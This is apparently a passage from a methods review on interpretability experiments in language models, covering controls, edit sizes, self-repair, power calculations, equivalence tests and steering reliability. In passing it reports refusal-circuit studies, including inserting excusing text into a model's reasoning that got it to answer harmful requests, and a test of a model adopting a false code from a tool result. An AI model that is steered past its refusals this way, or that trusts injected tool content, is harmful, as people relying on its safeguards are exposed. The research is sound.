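| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) | 1 of 12 |
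| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.00047 (0.00020 to 0.00075) | 6 of 12 |

The directions represented the cue almost perfectly in all four models, but editing along them did very little. In Qwen3-1.7B, editing had no detectable effect, so there was nothing for a control to explain. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement edit had an effect distinguishable from zero, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

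Erasure in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect in the study, 0.0028. This exceeded the effect of the covariance-matched direction in all three sets, by 0.0032 to 0.0038, and the intervals for these differences excluded zero. That control alone would have made the result look specific to the cue, but erasing the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, with intervals reaching as high as 100 per cent.

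The cue direction's effect was larger than the shuffled direction's by 0.0011, 0.0007 and 0.0011 in the three sets, and the intervals for the first and third differences also excluded zero. A rule that required only a difference whose interval excluded zero would have passed those two sets. The limit of 0.50 on the control's share is stricter, and better suited to a claim that the cue's identity accounts for most of an effect.

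The published rule is also unclear about whether a model has to beat both controls. When each comparison is judged separately, one in Llama-3.2-3B met all three conditions, against the covariance-matched control in one set. According to the reported figures, two comparisons in Qwen3-8B also did. Eftekharizadeh recorded both models as failures, which is correct only if a pass requires beating both controls. A plan with several controls should specify whether a model must beat all of them.

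In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection split (interval 0.0003 to 0.0035), and neither control had a detectable effect. On the test split, the effect of erasing was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. Stopping at the selection split could have led Eftekharizadeh to report an effect that did not reproduce on new questions.

Replacing met the criterion in this model. The effect's interval excluded zero, and in all three sets the shuffled-label control produced only 16 to 23 per cent of the effect and the covariance-matched control 1 to 4 per cent. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass but gives two other possible explanations, one of which came from an audit of the edits. The other is that changing the cue from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion, so the effect might reflect agreement rather than which option the cue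 named.

### Auditing the size of the edits

Scaling every direction to length one does not make the edits equal. Erasing removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction, and replacing moves the state by the difference between the two cues along it:

size of erasing edit = |⟨h, v⟩|

size of replacing edit = |⟨h(X′) − h(X), v⟩|

The angle brackets denote the part of a vector that lies along v. If a state extends 6 units along one direction and 2 along another, erasing the first part changes the state three times as much as erasing the second.

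In Llama-3.2-1B, the erasing edits were similar in size for the cue direction and its controls, but the replacing edits were much larger for the cue direction. The typical replacing edit for the shuffled-label control was 0.355 to 0.385 times the size of the cue direction's, and the typical edit for the covariance-matched control was 0.077 to 0.087 times the size. The cue direction's replacing edits could therefore have had a larger effect because of their size, regardless of the information they carried.

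If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a rough calculation suggests that a shuffled-label edit as large as the real one would have produced about 40 to 65 per cent of the cue direction's effect, instead of 16 to 23 per cent. The result would then probably have failed, because the upper end of the interval had to be below 0.50.

The audit also shows that the shuffled-label direction still contained information about the cue. When the cue changed, the state moved more than a third as far along that direction as along the real one, compared with less than a tenth for the covariance-matched direction. Shuffling the labels changed how the fit combined the differences between states, but each was still a difference between two cues. The 61 to 76 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B may therefore overstate how much of the effect was unrelated to the cue. Edit size does not explain the failure, because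 the shuffled edit in that comparison was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one.

Under Eftekharizadeh's own framework, a causal interpretation requires comparable edits, but the criterion could be met without them. A fourth condition could have required the control's typical edit to be, for example, between 0.75 and 1.33 times the size of the real one, with results outside that range reported as undecided. The pass in Llama-3.2-1B would then have been undecided, as would the comparisons in which the control had an unfair advantage. In Qwen3-8B, the control edits for erasing were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the real ones, and in Llama-3.2-3B the covariance-matched edit was about 1.9 times as large.

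Replacement edits, however, would almost never meet such a condition. The cue direction is chosen to be the one along which the state moves when the cue changes, so an edit along nearly any other direction is smaller. In all four models, both control edits were less than half the size of the real one. A researcher could enlarge the control edits to match, but they would then push the state outside its normal range, which the real edit does not do. It would be better to choose one distance in advance and move the state by that distance along every direction. Eftekharizadeh mentions an equal-size design but leaves it for a separate study.

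Eftekharizadeh kept the rule unchanged and did not rescale or rerun anything. Adding a size condition after the only pass appeared would have let the result determine the rule, even though the condition would have made the test stricter. It would also have been hard to choose a limit impartially when everyone could see which results each limit would remove. The preprint reports the pass and the audited edit sizes together, so readers can apply their own limit.

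## Checking that an experiment could have found an effect

Controls help to interpret an effect, but not the lack of one. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the component may play no part in the behaviour, or other components may have compensated for the change, the output measure may already have been at its limit, or the sample may have been too small. A null result counts against a claim only if the experiment would probably have detected the effect had it existed.

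### Components that compensate for each other

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's leading answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because replacing a layer's output should also impair the later layers that rely on it. The total effect was smaller on most of their 1,209 factual prompts and in most layers.

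When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18 on one prompt, later layers made up for part of the loss. The attention in layer 20 contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

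Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed number.

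Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before its final scoring step, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the length of that vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to S′ and whatever remains is larger after the division:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, even though no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They present this figure only as a rough guide, and they capped each value between 0 and 100 per cent, which can inflate an average. To limit this effect of normalisation, they suggest freezing the normalisation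 factor during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most.

When heads are removed from a model, other heads can compensate and hide nearly all of the effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

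Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method also requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

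Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components switch on after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps towards their values on a matched statement of the opposite kind. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these were counterweights, which push against the main neurons' signal. On this account, an ablation only releases opposition that was already present.

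Under either account, ablating one component can understate its importance. The accounts differ on whether the source of compensation can be detected in the intact model, since a counterweight can have a measurable effect there and a fully dormant backup has none. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found compensation in a vision model too, and used disturbances of equal size to show that it depended on what the removed block had computed.

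### Interventions that are too weak or in the wrong place

An ablation can be too weak to reveal an effect, because its strength depends on the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues express that strength as a fraction of the natural difference between two matched prompts:

k = (original value − replacement value) / (original value − value on the matched prompt)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matched false one, a natural change of 4. Replacing the 6 with an average of 5 changes the activation by a quarter of the natural change (k = 0.25), while replacing it with zero changes it by 1.5 times the natural change (k = 1.5). A plan that specifies only "ablation" therefore doesn't determine the strength of the intervention, and the neuron could seem unimportant under one kind of ablation and important under the other.

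Whether an experiment can find an effect also depends on where it intervenes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured how well models distinguish AI-generated German texts from human-written ones, using a sensitivity score on which zero means chance. On summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 afterwards. To find where the change arose, Laubrock patched activations from the fine-tuned version into the original. Patching the tokens of the text at layer 16 left the score at 0.43.

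The same patch at layers 2 to 12 lowered the score to between 0.21 and 0.33, so the null result at layer 16 does not establish that fine-tuning left the model's representation of the text unchanged. By layer 16, information from the text had already reached later positions in the prompt through the lower layers, and patching the text's own positions could no longer remove it. Patching the later positions at layer 16 lowered the score to −0.42. Laubrock therefore warns that the lack of an effect at layer 16 does not make the text's activations irrelevant.

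*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a similar error in a study of how models refuse harmful requests. Patches that removed harmful content from Llama-3.1-8B had consistent effects of −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but only −0.014 at layer 16. Because adding harmful content still had an effect at layer 16, Llama's refusal seemed easy to trigger and hard to reverse. On a scale where positive values indicate this asymmetry, Llama scored 0.82 at layer 16 and −0.28 at layer 12, where the interval included zero. Llama had apparently determined its answer before layer 16. In OLMo-3-7B, removing harmful content still had a clear effect at layer 16, so the same layer would not suit both models.

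### Outcomes that cannot move or are too coarse

An effect can also disappear because the outcome is already at or near its limit. When Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests, OLMo's refusal score changed by −0.083, but Llama's changes varied widely in both directions, with a median of 0.029. The same patch moved Llama's moral judgements consistently, so it was working. Llama already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, which left its refusal score little room to move. The changes in Llama's score also became more scattered as the requests became more severe, as we would expect if this limit were the cause.

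Another test inserted text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Text that condemned a request made the model refuse all seven harmless requests it had previously answered. Text that excused a request did not make it answer any of seven harmful requests. Refusal of the harmful requests had started at the ceiling, so these results do not establish that reasoning can only push the model towards refusal.

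Zero out of seven is also weak evidence. If the true rate were 35 per cent, seven failures in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. In a later test with graded excuses, the strong version made the model answer 6 of 10 harmful requests, and 5 of 10 in a replication. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the original null result to saturation. But the later requests also started at the ceiling, so the first excuses may have been too weak.

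Coarse measures cause similar problems. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, so counting answers could show almost nothing, but the difference in log-probability between the two answers still varied from text to text.

Reblitz-Richardson found a more misleading case when steering Llama along a direction associated with harmfulness. Steering reversed none of 100 replies, but it had a large effect on the margin between the two possible replies, pushing it further from zero, where the reply would change. The margin averaged −1.8 without steering, and steering moved it by a further −2.1 or −2.6, depending on the strength. Random directions of the same length mostly pushed the margin towards zero, and the most disruptive of them reversed well over half of the replies. Counting only reversals would have shown no effect for the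 harmfulness direction and a strong effect for at least one random direction.

A graded measure needs its own control. In the GPT-OSS test, stronger excuses steadily moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction, but about one random direction in five showed as much movement. Reblitz-Richardson therefore didn't treat the movement as confirming the change in behaviour, and relied on the replies alone.

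### Positive controls

A positive control applies the main test's procedure to an effect known to exist. If the procedure fails to detect that effect, a null result in the main test is uninformative.

Reblitz-Richardson's clearest example is a geometric measurement that did not change any activations. It tested whether the direction associated with refusal lay within a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content. The score was the share of a direction's length inside the subspace, from 0 to 1. At the token just before OLMo's reply, 95 per cent of covariance-matched random directions scored below 0.557, which was the reference value. The positive controls, directions already known to represent moral content, scored only 0.40 to 0.47. A rule that required a direction to beat the reference would therefore have classed these controls as unrelated to moral content, so a low score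 for refusal at that token could not show that the overlap was absent.

The test failed because activations at that token vary along few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one axis. If ten axes had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. The measured ratio was 14.7 at OLMo's decision token and at least 40 at tokens in the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a typical random direction has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in any three of them. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as a typical random direction.

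A covariance-matched control can even become impossible to beat. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, so most of the random directions pointed largely along it. This raised the reference value to 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance can fix the problem, but it can also remove real structure.

A positive control can reveal a saturated outcome, a coarse measure or an unsuitable layer if it uses the same prompts, site and metric as the main test. Its effect also has to be about as small as the effects the main test is meant to detect. A control that recovers the whole gap between the clean and corrupted scores shows that the code works, but the experiment could still miss an effect a tenth as large.

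A positive control cannot show whether the tested component has a backup, because the control acts on something else. To check for a backup, the researcher can compare the component's direct and total effects, or ablate the component together with likely backups. If the joint damage far exceeds the sum of the separate effects, a small effect from ablating the component alone is not evidence that it is unimportant.

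These examples come from a single author's research programme on four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the paper includes only the errors that were found. One error in an earlier paper by the same author went unnoticed until a fresh review after publication.

### Calculating power

Power depends on the smallest effect of interest (δ), the standard deviation of the effect across prompts (σ) and the number of prompts (n). The standard error of the average is σ/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the average has to lie at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For 90 per cent power, the true effect has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond that point, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the value 1.282 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

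n = ((1.960 + 1.282) × σ / δ)²

With σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.10, the result is 168.1, so the study needs 169 prompts. With 35 prompts, the standard error is 0.068 and the true effect is 1.48 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 required for significance. The chance of a significant result is about 32 per cent.

| Prompts | Smallest average that is significant | Power for a true effect of 0.10 | Effect detectable with 90% power |
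|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.133 | 32% | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.098 | 52% | 0.16 |
| 126 | 0.070 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 169 | 0.060 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 246 | 0.050 | 98% | 0.08 |

A small study also exaggerates the effects it detects. With 35 prompts, any significant positive average is at least 0.133, a third larger than the true effect of 0.10.

The required number of prompts depends on the estimate of σ. If σ is actually 0.5, 169 prompts give 74 per cent power, and the study needs 263 to reach its planned power. If the effect has to exceed that of a control, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two effects. When each effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 and they vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.57, and the study needs 337 prompts. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the original requirement from 169 prompts to 297.

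The same formula applies to a threshold other than zero. In the sentiment study, the claim passes if the lower end of the interval is above 0.50, so δ is the distance between the true recovery and 0.50. If the true recovery is 0.60, 169 pairs of reviews give a 90 per cent chance of passing. If it is 0.52, the study needs about 4,200 pairs for the same chance. A true claim will often end up undecided when the true value is barely above the threshold.

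Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating power from saved results before starting a new run. In Llama, the planned comparison was a ratio whose interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Doing the calculation first prevented a futile run, because the denominator came from the saturated refusal score and no feasible number of extra requests could have narrowed the interval enough.

Low power can also make two similar effects look different. In an early analysis of 11 pairs of requests, one patch's effect exceeded the smallest detectable effect and another's did not, and Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the model used information other than what the second patch carried. A direct comparison with 23 pairs showed that the second patch had a smaller effect of the same kind. A claim that two effects differ needs a test of the difference between them, with its own power calculation.

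### What the plan should require

Suppose the sentiment study adds its direction only at the last token of each review. The plan could include these checks, with thresholds based on the exploratory data:

| Possible problem | Check | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No room for the score to move | Gap between scores on favourable and unfavourable reviews | Average of at least 3 logits |
| Wrong layer or token | Replace the whole activation there with the one from the favourable review | Average recovery of at least 0.80 |
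| Small effects do not register | Move the activation part of the way towards the one from the favourable review, by a fraction that gave a recovery of 0.15 in exploration | Interval wholly above zero |
| Too few reviews | Standard error of the main result | At most 0.031 |

The third check uses a control effect of 0.15 because an effect of exactly 0.10 would fail the check in about one run in ten, even with 169 pairs and an experiment that works correctly. An effect of 0.15 would pass more than 99 per cent of the time if recovery varied as much as in the main test. If the study also erases the direction, the plan should include a joint ablation to look for backup mechanisms.

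If any required check fails, the run is uninformative and counts as neither a success nor a failure. The researcher reports which check failed and returns to the exploratory data to fix the design before testing it on new reviews. This rule must also apply to favourable results, because enforcing the checks only after null results would discard evidence against the claim and keep evidence for it.

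It is safest to run the checks before computing the main result, so that the result cannot influence how strictly the researcher applies them. A script can report the standard error without showing the average. If all the checks pass and the direction still has no detectable effect, the researcher needs an equivalence test to determine whether the interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect that matters.

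## Deciding what null and partial results will mean

An experiment that passes its checks produces an interval, which the researcher then has to interpret. In the sentiment study, the claim is that one direction is the main carrier of sentiment in film reviews. The threshold of 0.50 and the equivalence range of ±0.10 divide the values of average recovery into regions, so the researcher can state in the plan what to conclude for every position of the 95 per cent interval.

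| Position of the interval | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly above 0.50 | 0.56 to 0.70 | Pass, if the direction also beats its controls |
| Wholly between 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.38 | The direction has an effect, but too small a one for a main carrier, so the claim fails |
| Wholly within ±0.10 | −0.04 to 0.07 | Practical absence: any effect is too small to matter, so the claim fails |
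| Wholly below −0.10 | −0.35 to −0.21 | The direction pushes the answer the wrong way, so the claim fails |
| Wholly below 0.50, but crossing 0.10 or −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | The claim fails, but whether the effect matters is undecided |
| Crossing 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.61 | Undecided |

The example intervals vary in width to make the categories easy to see. Under the study's limit on the standard error, a real interval would be at most about 0.12 wide, but even an interval that narrow can be undecided. For example, an interval from 0.45 to 0.57 is far beyond the equivalence range, but the effect could still be above or below 0.50.

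The table needs a row for effects in the wrong direction because predictions sometimes come out reversed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of activation geometry in the Gemma model, predicted that a measure of curvature would be higher in planes defined by active features, and found the opposite. Its plan based each verdict on where the interval fell relative to a threshold for effects large enough to matter. That makes it hard to attribute the reversal to a choice made during the analysis, though it doesn't explain why it happened.

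Categories can also overlap by accident. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents working under a file of written rules, classifies a hypothesis as supported if the interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, refuted if the interval lies inside the equivalence range, and inconclusive otherwise. For rates, the equivalence range is ten percentage points either way, so a hypothesis would be both supported and refuted if the interval ran from 2 to 6 points in the predicted direction. The sentiment study avoids this problem because a pass requires much more than a nonzero effect.

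### Why "not significant" does not mean "absent"

If a result is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, its 95 per cent interval includes zero but may also include large effects. Suppose a small version of the sentiment study gives an interval of −0.28 to 0.32 and a larger version gives −0.04 to 0.07, so neither result is significant. The first is compatible with a recovery of 0.30, three times the limit of the equivalence range, while the second includes only effects too small to matter.

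Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe the same habit in the life sciences.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because a tiny effect would produce almost the same data. An equivalence test instead tries to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher sets a lower bound Δ_L and an upper bound Δ_U, then tests whether the true effect could be as low as the lower bound or as high as the upper one. For an average M with standard error SE, the test statistics are:

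t_L = (M − Δ_L) / SE

t_U = (M − Δ_U) / SE

In a large sample, with a 5 per cent error rate, the researcher concludes that the effect lies between the bounds if t_L is at least 1.645 and t_U is at most −1.645.

The interval of −0.04 to 0.07 is centred on 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.028. With bounds of ±0.10, t_L is 4.1 and t_U is −3.0, so both tests succeed. The interval of −0.28 to 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.153. With the same bounds, t_L is 0.8 and t_U is −0.5, so both tests fail.

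The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies within the bounds. That interval leaves 5 per cent in each tail, with one tail for each test. Running two tests requires no correction because the true effect can't lie beyond both bounds at once. The outcome table uses the stricter 95 per cent interval throughout. With an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.028, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval is 0.096 and that of the 95 per cent interval is 0.105, so the plan has to specify which interval applies.

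Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes a somewhat larger sample than detecting one. Lakens gives a formula that, for pairs of reviews and the stricter interval, becomes:

n = ((1.960 + 1.645) × σ / δ)²

The second figure is 1.645 instead of the earlier 1.282 because chance can push the estimate past either bound, so the researcher splits the permitted 10 per cent risk of missing equivalence between them. With σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.10, the study needs 208 pairs if the true effect is exactly zero, and about 670 if it is 0.05, halfway to the bound. Detecting an effect of 0.10 needs 169 pairs.

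An effect can be statistically significant but practically absent. An interval of 0.02 to 0.08 excludes zero but lies within the equivalence range, so it counts as practical absence in the table. Tomek and colleagues point out that large samples often produce such results because they can detect very small effects.

Lakens describes an experiment with 21 people in each group, in which people who had seen organic food judged moral offences more harshly. A replication with 184 people found a nonsignificant difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The replicators had set the bounds at ±0.384 points, the effect that the original experiment would have had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting. The test statistics were 3.14 and −2.69, so the replication ruled out effects of 0.384 points or more in either direction, though a smaller effect could still exist.

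### Choosing the equivalence range beforehand

If researchers choose the range of effects that counts as negligible after seeing a null result, they can always make it wide enough for the effect to look absent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest symmetrical range that would contain the 90 per cent interval for each null result. It presents these ranges only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. In one replication with 33 observations, the estimate was −0.082 standard deviations and the narrowest range was ±0.427. The study classes this result as inconclusive because an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be too large to dismiss.

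If there is no theory to base the range on, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is practical, but smaller studies get a wider range and so an easier test. With 35 pairs of reviews, the smallest effect that the sentiment study could detect with 90 per cent power is 0.22, and using that as the range would let the researcher call a recovery of 0.20 absent. The range of ±0.10 has a better basis, because irrelevant rewording moves the score by about that much.

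### What a pass or a failure establishes

Eftekharizadeh proposes an asymmetric rule for interpreting results. A pass is necessary for a causal claim but may not be sufficient, and a failure means only that the claim is "not established".

A pass may not be enough, because the real and control edits must also be comparable in size, and the two inputs must differ only in the variable that the claim names. Eftekharizadeh's one passing result met neither condition. In the sentiment study, favourable reviews might also be longer or more formal than unfavourable ones. A direction that represented length could then pass, and the researcher would mistake it for a sentiment direction.

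If a sentiment direction fails the test, the result applies only to that direction, at the site and strength tested, and to the outcome measured. It is not evidence that the model does not use sentiment, because the model could represent sentiment along another direction, in a nonlinear form that no single direction captures, or in components that the experiment did not change.

The rule is sometimes too cautious because precise and imprecise null results both count as "not established". Eftekharizadeh's largest effect was 0.0028 times the effect of changing the cue. With an equivalence range of ±0.10, one could reasonably conclude that those edits had practically no effect on the explanation's first word, although the cue could still influence the explanation by another route.

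Researchers can draw a stronger negative conclusion when the claim predicts an effect of a definite size and a working experiment rules that size out. In a hypothetical physiology example from Tomek and colleagues, a drug halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that such a loss of force would require a change of about 0.3 pH units. If the measured change lies within ±0.1 units, acidification isn't enough to explain the loss.

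The sentiment claim can fail in the same way. A direction counts as a main carrier only if it recovers at least 0.50, so an interval of 0.22 to 0.38 refutes the claim for that direction, layer and strength. Almost no single test could refute a vaguer claim, such as that the model uses sentiment somewhere.

A null result from a broader intervention can support a broader negative conclusion. Replacing the whole activation at a layer replaces its component along every direction, so if this has no effect, the result counts against every direction there, unless the effects of different directions cancel out. In the sentiment study, one check is that replacing the whole activation recovers at least 0.80. If the check passes and the chosen direction still has practically no effect, the researcher probably intervened in the right place but chose the wrong direction.

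Some null results look more precise than they are. Nearly all the effects of Eftekharizadeh's edits on the text of explanations were exactly zero. The model always wrote its most probable next word, so the text stayed identical unless an edit changed which word was most probable. An interval from 0 to 0 would fit inside any equivalence range, but here it reflects a coarse measurement, so Eftekharizadeh does not treat exact zeros as evidence of equivalence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* similarly classes intervals of zero width as inconclusive, and it gives no verdict on fewer than 20 observations.

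A p-value of 1 can mislead in the same way, because a reader could easily mistake it for strong evidence of no difference. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 was more likely to adopt a false code from a software tool than from ordinary text. The model adopted the code from ordinary text in all 60 trials, so the tool could not do better. It adopted the code from the tool in 57. The result did not meet the registered criterion, and the p-value was exactly 1, but the paper states that this was not an equivalence result.

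### Explanations that fit every result

Without an outcome table, a researcher can usually explain a null or partial result without giving up the claim. If erasing the sentiment direction has no effect, the researcher can say that sentiment is "redundant" or "distributed". If adding it has a partial effect, the researcher can say that the direction "contributes to" sentiment. Either explanation may be true, and models do contain components that compensate for one another. But if the researcher would have accepted the claim after any result, the actual result is not evidence for it.

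In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a related practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which a researcher presents a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. A researcher may propose a new explanation after a failed test, as long as readers can tell that the data suggested it.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The invented probabilities below show what happens when a researcher reinterprets unwelcome results.

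| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Partial effect | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| No effect | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Under a fixed rule, only a result above the threshold counts as support. Such a result has a probability of 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 16. If the researcher also counts partial effects as "contributes to" and null effects as "redundant", the probability of a favourable reading rises to 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, and the ratio falls to about 1.06.

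The updated odds that a claim is true are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the claim starts with a 20 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 4. A pass under the fixed rule raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A favourable reading under the loose rule raises the probability only to 21 per cent. The loose rule also hides evidence against the claim. A null effect is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and on its own it would reduce the probability from 20 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

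Changing the method after each failure has a similar effect. If researchers try up to ten independent methods, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a false claim has a 40 per cent chance of eventually passing, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most 2.5. Eftekharizadeh allows researchers to replace a method that fails during development, but not one that fails on the test split.

The researcher can still investigate redundancy by turning it into a claim that could fail. For example, the plan could name two backup directions and allow a report of redundancy only if a joint ablation did more damage, by a stated margin, than the separate ablations combined. The plan could also reserve "contributes to" for effects that beat the controls and whose intervals lie wholly between 0.10 and 0.50.

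### Steering that reverses on some inputs

An average recovery of 0.30 could mean that steering recovers 0.30 on every pair of reviews, or that it recovers 0.90 on 60 per cent of pairs and −0.60 on the rest. Both results belong in the second row of the outcome table, but in the latter case steering makes the model's answers worse on 40 per cent of pairs.

Steering often works on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and character. For each question, they applied seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the two answers. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite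 of its intended effect. All 40 datasets contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several, almost half the questions did.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It compared steering vectors made from several types of prompt, using 250 training and 500 test examples for each combination of prompt type and dataset. Vectors from every prompt type raised the average logit difference across datasets, but 29 to 43 per cent of examples moved in the opposite direction. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the examples did, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

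Part of the variation comes from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that A and B were the intended answer equally often, as were "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The models were still easier to steer when the intended answer had a particular letter or word, which differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation on some datasets but left a large part unexplained on most. A researcher who saw only the average could conclude that a vector represents a behaviour even when its effect depends heavily on how the question presents the options.

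The plan for the sentiment study could address uneven effects in two ways. It could add a second criterion, for example that recovery is below −0.10 on no more than 10 per cent of pairs, and require both criteria to be met for any claim about how the direction affects reviews in general. It could also have the model answer with letters, with A meaning "positive" in half of the prompts and "negative" in the other half, and report the two halves separately. If the direction merely made one letter more likely, its effect would have the expected sign in one half and the opposite sign in the other.

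Partial results also change when later papers summarise them. Tan and colleagues tested their vectors on prompts with added instructions and concluded that the vectors generalised reasonably well, though with weaker effects on average, especially in Qwen. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises these tests as consistently showing weaker effects. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto rejects a summary of this kind because some effects were stronger under the new prompts. The correlation between effects under the old and new prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

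### What happened to Pinto's predictions

Pinto's study shows how outcomes defined in advance work when several predictions fail. One prediction concerned Gemma-3-12B, which the study had not yet tested. Pinto had a formula for predicting the difference between chat and agent settings in the dose needed to produce half of the full steering effect. The formula had ranked the first five models perfectly, which would happen by chance once in 120 attempts. For Gemma, Pinto predicted that the agent would need a higher dose than chat and that the scaled difference would be the largest among the six models. Under the plan, the prediction would be refuted if the agent needed a clearly lower dose or if the scaled difference was smaller than Llama's.

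The agent reached half of the full effect at 62 per cent of the chat dose, so the prediction failed on both counts. The plan allowed a verdict of "not applicable" if the measurements failed a validity check, but they passed. Pinto reports the formula as refuted and doesn't use its good fit to earlier models to defend it.

Another failed prediction changed the interpretation of earlier work. In a previous study, Pinto could not calculate the gain ratio for three families of models. With a wider range of doses, Pinto could calculate it in every case, contrary to the prediction. Pinto concluded that the earlier failures were due to the doses tested and not to a property of the models.

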